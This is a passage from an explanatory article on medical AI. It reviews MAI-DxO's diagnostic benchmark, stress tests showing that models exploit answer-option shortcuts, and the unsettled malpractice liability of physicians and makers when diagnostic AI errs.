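A bigger problem is the choice of cases. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asks whether the system is "finding zebras, not recognising horses", a reference to the advice to medical students that hoofbeats usually mean horses. None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore couldn't measure false positives, which matter a lot in a clinic where most patients have nothing rare.

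### The Illusion of Readiness

Lungren is also an author of *The Illusion of Readiness*, a sceptical paper from Microsoft that lists him near the end of its 28 authors. Gu and colleagues tested six leading models that scored well on medical questions with images, changing the questions to find out how the models got them right.

The simplest change was to remove the image. GPT-5's score on multiple-choice questions from the NEJM then fell from 80.9% to 67.6%. On questions from *JAMA*, another medical journal, its score fell only from 86.6% to 82.9%, so most of those questions hardly tested whether it could interpret images.

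The researchers then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Guessing among the five options should give 20%, but GPT-5 scored 37.7% without the image. It may have memorized some of the questions, many of which are online, or learned which answers tend to be correct. The older GPT-4o usually declined to answer, as a doctor would want, and so scored 3.4%.

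The next test replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, which should make a question easier. GPT-5's score rose from 66.3% to 90.9% with the image but fell to 20%, the rate for guessing, without it. GPT-5 had apparently been using the original wrong options to infer the right answer.

In another test, the researchers took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. Gu and colleagues concede that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret. Still, 51.7% is far above chance, so the model often used the new image.

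Other results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The abstract says that models "flip answers under trivial prompt changes", but when the researchers shuffled the order of the options, GPT-5 answered ten fewer of 175 questions correctly without the image and eight more correctly with it. The researchers attribute the improvement largely to chance but treat the decline as evidence of shortcuts.

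The paper's overall robustness score is also flawed. It averages 1 − *f* over five tests, where *f* is a model's fragility on each. For the first test, *f* is the drop in accuracy without images, averaged over all the questions. This is about 0.07 for GPT-5 and 0.12 for GPT-4o, so GPT-4o counts as more fragile, even though a model that relies on the images ought to do worse without them. The second test penalizes the opposite behavior, scoring above chance without the image, so the individual test results are more informative than the average.

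Gu and colleagues also asked general models to write chest X-ray reports, the area Lungren was known for. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o on all five measures of report quality, and MedVERSA, a model made for medical images, beat both on all five. This supports the orchestrator's design, which pairs a general model with specialist ones. It also shows that a newer model with better exam scores can be worse at a particular clinical task.

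Gu and colleagues didn't test the models on patients either, so none of this proves that the models would harm them. They found real improvement from one generation of models to the next, even under the harder conditions. But the tests undermine the inference that a model with a high score understands medicine.

Similar problems turn up in cases without images. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) changed how cases were presented to GPT-5 and three other models. When the researchers introduced contradictions, GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgment in 5 of 40 cases in which the other three stayed correct. But all four models recognized urgent problems equally well.

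### How much of the criticism applies to MAI-DxO?

MAI-DxO's test avoids some of these problems. It has no answer options, so a model can't infer the right answer from the wrong ones, and the model has to select which facts to request. Nori and colleagues kept the 56 newest cases hidden until the system was finished. Most of these cases appeared after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on the 56 as on the rest, so memorization can't explain much of its score.

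However, the test leaves out image interpretation, the skill that Gu and colleagues found most fragile. The Gatekeeper answers in words, so when a player orders a CT scan, the reply describes what a physician has already seen in it. A high score is therefore little evidence that the system could work from the images themselves.

*Science* published a newer version of the study on October 22, 2026, that addresses two of the main objections to the preprint. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the 304 cases correctly. Physicians scored 22% unaided and 36% with textbooks and online references, so the preprint's ban on looking things up had lowered their scores considerably. The new study also included more typical cases from emergency departments, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

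The system's lead shrinks from 61 points to 47 when the physicians can use references, and to 33 on the emergency cases. That is still a very large lead. The emergency result matters more because it is the first sign that the advantage isn't limited to rare diseases. However, the study compared the system with individual physicians, not teams of specialists.

One example from the paper suggests what the five roles add to a newer model. A patient had months of falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. According to 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news article, GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and never found the cause. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to the patient's earlier stomach surgery and low-fruit diet, and a vitamin C test confirmed scurvy.

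Microsoft next plans to run a prospective study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston but has given no start date. Real patients will interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those physicians make independently. Patients may describe their symptoms vaguely or forget to mention something, which the Gatekeeper never does. The study could show whether the system is still accurate when they do, but only a trial that also follows their treatment could show whether patients end up healthier.

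## Who answers for harm when medical AI is wrong?

In the United States, the physician is usually responsible when medical AI causes harm. Most medical AI is assistive, so the physician still makes the decision. Malpractice liability then depends on whether the physician met the standard of care, meaning what a competent physician of the same specialty would do. Rebecca Cady, a hospital risk officer, told the trade magazine Modern Healthcare in 2019 that physicians could not avoid liability "by pointing at problems with the AI system".

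In the same article, Cohen's *Liability concerns may pose roadblock for hospital AI* (2019), Lungren compared assistive AI to a "physician GPS", with the physician ultimately in charge. His center was then working on systems to detect brain aneurysms and diagnose appendicitis, but he said developing them did not mean having "a solid road map for deployments".

The GPS comparison fits the law better than it fits radiology. A driver can see that the road ahead is closed, but a radiologist who has overlooked a small bleed may still not see it after the software flags it, and then has to decide whether the alarm is false.

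### Do explanations protect physicians?

Earlier that year, Harned, Lungren and Rajpurkar (2019) had made a hopeful case for physicians in *Machine Vision, Medical AI, and Malpractice*. Zach Harned was a Stanford law student, and Pranav Rajpurkar was a lead author on the CheXNet paper. They noted that physicians may not trust software that even its designers can't fully explain, and may expect lawsuits if they rely on it. But imaging models were becoming easier to interpret, and they concluded that this and AI's other abilities create "an opportunity to argue that the technology actually minimizes physician liability".

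A defense lawyer could make that argument, but courts may not accept it. It could work in two ways. AI might prevent the error, so nobody is harmed or sues. If harm does occur, an explanation might help the physician show that following or overruling the system was reasonable.

The first way depends on whether AI makes physicians more accurate, which so far has good support only for narrow tasks. The second is weaker. Imaging models' outputs are commonly explained with heat maps, like the CheXNeXt one that was centered on a chest drain, which show which areas mattered but not why. An explanation can also help the patient's lawyer, because the jury will probably see the heat map if it had a bright patch over a tumor that the radiologist dismissed.

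### Suing the maker

A patient can also sue the company that made the software. One of the two legal questions Harned and colleagues examined is whether software counts as a "product". If it does, the maker can face strict liability, which means paying for harm from a defect even if nobody was careless. If it is a service, the patient has to prove negligence. *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software* explains that courts have hesitated to call software a product because it is intangible and often resembles a service. It adds that one injury can lead to both a product suit against the maker and a malpractice suit against the physician.

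Lanphear (2026), a defense lawyer, writes in *AI Enters the Exam Room* that courts have since become more willing to treat software as a product. In 2023 a federal court in California let design claims against social media companies proceed because features such as parental controls resembled tangible products. In 2024 a federal court in Florida held that the dating app Grindr was a product. Neither case involved medicine, so they show only how a court might reason about a diagnostic system.

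Legislation is moving in the same direction, though more slowly in the US than in Europe. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill, would define AI systems as products, but Lanphear thinks it is unlikely to pass. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software and AI even when a company supplies them as a service, and bars companies from escaping liability by contract.

AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, reports that Oregon has barred AI from using titles such as "nurse", that Illinois has restricted AI therapy without a licensed professional, and that Texas is scrutinizing AI in insurance decisions. None of these state measures settles who pays for a misread scan. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a 2026 white paper from a surgeons' society, still treats as unresolved whether anyone besides the surgeon is responsible for a decision based on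 AI advice.

The other question that Harned and colleagues raised concerns the learned intermediary doctrine. Under this doctrine, a manufacturer meets its duty to warn by informing the physician, who then advises the patient. It assumes that the physician understands the product. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, told Modern Healthcare that with some AI the doctor doesn't know what is going on "because nobody knows what's going on". Sullivan and Schweikart (2019) raised a similar concern about recommendations that nobody can explain, in *Are Current Tort Liability Doctrines Adequate for Addressing Injury Caused by AI?*

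Better explanations could restore this defense, since a physician who can follow the system's reasoning is the informed intermediary that the doctrine assumes. But the more a physician could have understood, the more easily the maker can argue that the physician should have caught the error. Interpretability may therefore reduce the maker's liability more reliably than the physician's.

The defense is also limited to claims that the maker failed to warn, and does not cover claims that the design was defective. It is hard to apply to the tools Lanphear discusses, which let patients upload their own records and ask whether they need emergency care, because there may be no physician between the maker and the patient.

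### A maker that accepts liability

The argument about liability changes when AI is autonomous, meaning that no specialist reviews its output. The best-known early example is IDx-DR, which US regulators authorized to detect diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes) without a specialist. Its maker, IDx, says that in its contracts with healthcare organizations it accepts liability for the diagnosis. This follows the American Medical Association's position that developers of autonomous systems should manage liability for misdiagnosis.

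Michael Abramoff, the company's founder, argued that the system is for providers with no experience of this eye exam. He thought it would be wrong to give them a tool that makes a decision they can't make themselves and then hold them liable for the decision. This is a strong argument, and it also explains why makers of assistive systems seldom offer the same terms. Their customers are specialists who could, in principle, have reached the right answer alone.

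However, IDx's promise covers only the system's output, not the care that follows. Abramoff said liability applies when the system performs worse than its labeling. In the study that regulators reviewed, the system correctly identified 87.4% of cases of the disease and missed about one in eight. A single missed diagnosis might therefore be one of the expected errors, and showing that the system had underperformed would require results from many other patients. Still, a company that will pay for underperformance has a reason to keep checking its system after the sale.

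### The case for ignoring good advice

Price and two co-authors from Harvard Law School, Gerke and Glenn Cohen, made the main opposing argument in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2019. They considered what happens when AI recommends something other than standard care. Suppose the AI recommends an unusual dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. If her physician follows the advice and it harms her, the physician has departed from the standard of care and may well be liable. If the physician gives the usual dose and it fails, the standard of care is a defense, even if the AI was right.

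A physician worried about lawsuits therefore has little reason to follow unusual advice. The safest use of AI is to confirm what the physician would have done anyway, and Price and colleagues wrote that this may encourage physicians to "minimize the potential value of AI". But according to MedTech Dive, they also warned that physicians might one day be liable for failing to use correct advice that departs from standard care.

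Tinglong Dai, a business analytics expert, and his colleagues found a similar problem when they modeled how physicians make decisions with malpractice suits in mind. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) reports that the physicians in the model consulted AI least when they were unsure what to do, although one might expect them to consult it most then. The model shows how incentives could affect physicians, but observations of real physicians would be needed to show that they behave this way.

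Price and colleagues' argument applies more clearly to treatment than to radiology, Lungren's specialty. Drugs have standard doses, but there is no standard answer to whether a particular scan shows a bleed. A physician who prescribes five times the usual dose has departed from standard care in a way that a radiologist who agrees with the AI about a bleed has not. The more pressing problem in radiology is what happens when the AI finds something and the radiologist doesn't.

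### What Lungren's 2022 article changed

Lungren and Harned returned to the subject with Rowland, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2022) in *Digital health technology-specific risks for medical malpractice liability*. The article discussed two of Price and colleagues' scenarios, in which a physician could be liable for ignoring correct advice to give standard care or for following incorrect advice to depart from it. Rowland and colleagues called the framework speculative until court cases tested it.

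They still recommended interpretable tools, but claimed less for them than in 2019. They now described interpretability as "one way" liability "might be mitigated", alongside training physicians to use the tools and handle uncertainty. They also advised physicians to check their malpractice coverage. The article gives Lungren's affiliation as the AIMI Center, though he had probably joined Microsoft by then.

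One of their supporting points doesn't help radiologists much. They noted that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may exempt decision support software from oversight if the physician can review the basis for its advice, and took this as a sign of the value of interpretability. But the exemption also requires that the software not analyze medical images, so an imaging system can't qualify, however interpretable it is.

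Rowland and colleagues also cited a review of 477 closed malpractice cases from Harvard, in which reviewers judged that decision support could have prevented claims worth more than $40 million. This supports the idea that software can reduce liability by preventing mistakes. However, the review dates from 2014, before the imaging systems of Lungren's Stanford years, and the tools it considered included alerts about test results and electronic tracking, so it has little bearing on a disputed scan.

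### What mock jurors decided

The 2022 article also drew on the first experiment to test Price and colleagues' predictions. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited 2,000 US adults and gave each one of four versions of the ovarian cancer case. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The patient suffered harm in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, with higher ratings meaning less liability. The analysis excluded about a third of the participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks.

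Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. They surveyed US adults in 2023 and added German adults and physicians. The table gives the average ratings from both US samples:

| AI's advice and physician's decision | Tobia and colleagues, 2020 | Tacconelli and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
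| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 |

Price and colleagues' account of the law implies that rejecting the nonstandard dose should be much safer than accepting it. But participants rated accepting it slightly better in 2020, and in 2023 the two ratings were statistically equivalent. Tobia and colleagues concluded that liability law may even encourage physicians to use AI.

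The pattern held in the second experiment, but the differences were smaller. The advantage of accepting standard advice over rejecting it fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. Changes in recruitment may explain some of the drop, so it isn't clear that public attitudes changed. German physicians also rated accepting standard advice above rejecting it, and they made little distinction when the advice was nonstandard. Their views are relevant to liability because the court-appointed experts who strongly influence malpractice rulings in Germany come from their profession.

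These results weaken Price and colleagues' prediction but don't refute it. Real jurors hear experts from both sides argue about the standard of care, and most cases settle before a jury decides. But lawyers negotiate settlements with the likely verdict in mind, so jurors' instincts still matter in those cases.

In a study published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested the situation radiologists worry about. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public considered hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. One group heard nothing about AI. The other four heard that an AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned the AI's error rates.

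Participants were more likely to blame the radiologist if the AI had found the abnormality. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, from a company that sells imaging AI, reports that 72.9% sided against the radiologist in that situation. But AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that people judged the radiologist less harshly when they knew the AI's error rates. This makes sense, because overruling an alarm isn't obviously careless if half of the system's alarms are false.

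In the study, a correct alarm made the radiologist's position worse, which is evidence against the hope that AI protects physicians. The study partly supports Harned and colleagues' case for more transparent tools, but the information that helped was about how often the system errs, not how it reached its answer. In *JAMA*, Price and colleagues feared that physicians would ignore good advice. The study suggests that radiologists who expect blame for overruling a correct alarm may instead accept too many false ones and send healthy patients for more tests.

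In March 2026 Bernstein, Baird and three other researchers published a follow-up in *Nature Health*. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, describes a case in which the AI correctly flagged a 50-year-old's brain CT scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that is dangerous during a bleed, and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version of the case, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI and then again with it.

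The 282 participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Of those who heard about the single reading, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient, as did 74 of 140 (52.9%) who heard about the double reading. That is a large effect for a change in procedure, and it suggests that radiologists who disagree with AI are less likely to be blamed if they form an independent opinion first.

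However, the radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the patient was no better off in the second. Jurors were more forgiving because of how the mistake came about. Reading every scan twice would also use up some of the time AI is supposed to save. AJMC (2026) notes that it is unknown whether a double reading would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

### Who decides, and who checks

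By 2022 Lungren had co-written the sort of road map he had said was missing. *Implementation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, with Daye as lead author, covers who decides which tools to use, what they should consider, how to introduce the tools, and how to monitor them afterwards. Such governance also affects liability. Glenn Cohen suggests that if a hospital chooses a poor system without testing it, a court might compare this to giving privileges to an unqualified doctor.

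Modern Healthcare's 2019 advice to hospitals covered some of the same points. It recommended testing a system on the hospital's own data, writing contracts that specify who is liable, and setting a procedure for disagreements between physicians and AI. The mock-juror studies make that procedure look more important than it did in 2019.

Hospitals would have less to check if regulators demanded better evidence, and Lungren has criticized the FDA on this point. In *Conflicting information from the Food and Drug Administration*, Hernandez-Boussard, Lungren and Shah (2021) objected when the agency considered permanently exempting several kinds of low- and moderate-risk devices, including some AI systems, from premarket notification. In that notification, a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA's reasons included faster access, lower costs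 and a lack of documented adverse events. That lack is weak evidence of safety for AI, because a physician who misses a tumor that the software also missed may never report the software as a cause.

According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), premarket notification doesn't require a company to show in new patients that its device improves care. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of those 1,357 devices. Makers that take this easier route are also more exposed to lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that full premarket approval blocks many state-law claims against a device's maker, but in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) it had refused the same protection for a device cleared by notification.

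Others think the FDA regulates AI too much. AEI's *New FDA policies could limit the full value of AI in medicine* warns that tools which combine complex clinical information may count as medical devices, whatever their intended use. The agency moved toward lighter regulation on January 6, 2026, when it relaxed key requirements for decision support tools (Goodman and Morgan, 2026, *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*). That leaves hospitals and physicians to do more of the checking.

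Lungren's advice on generative AI makes this harder to organize. In *Ensuring useful adoption of generative artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Jindal, Lungren and Shah (2024) say they think older AI can deliver value when management introduces it, but they favor more bottom-up adoption of generative AI, in which staff find their own uses for it. Lungren was working at Microsoft, which sells such tools, when the article appeared. The approach suits a technology with many possible uses, but a committee can't test them all in advance, and a physician who finds a new use may have no error rates to show a jury.
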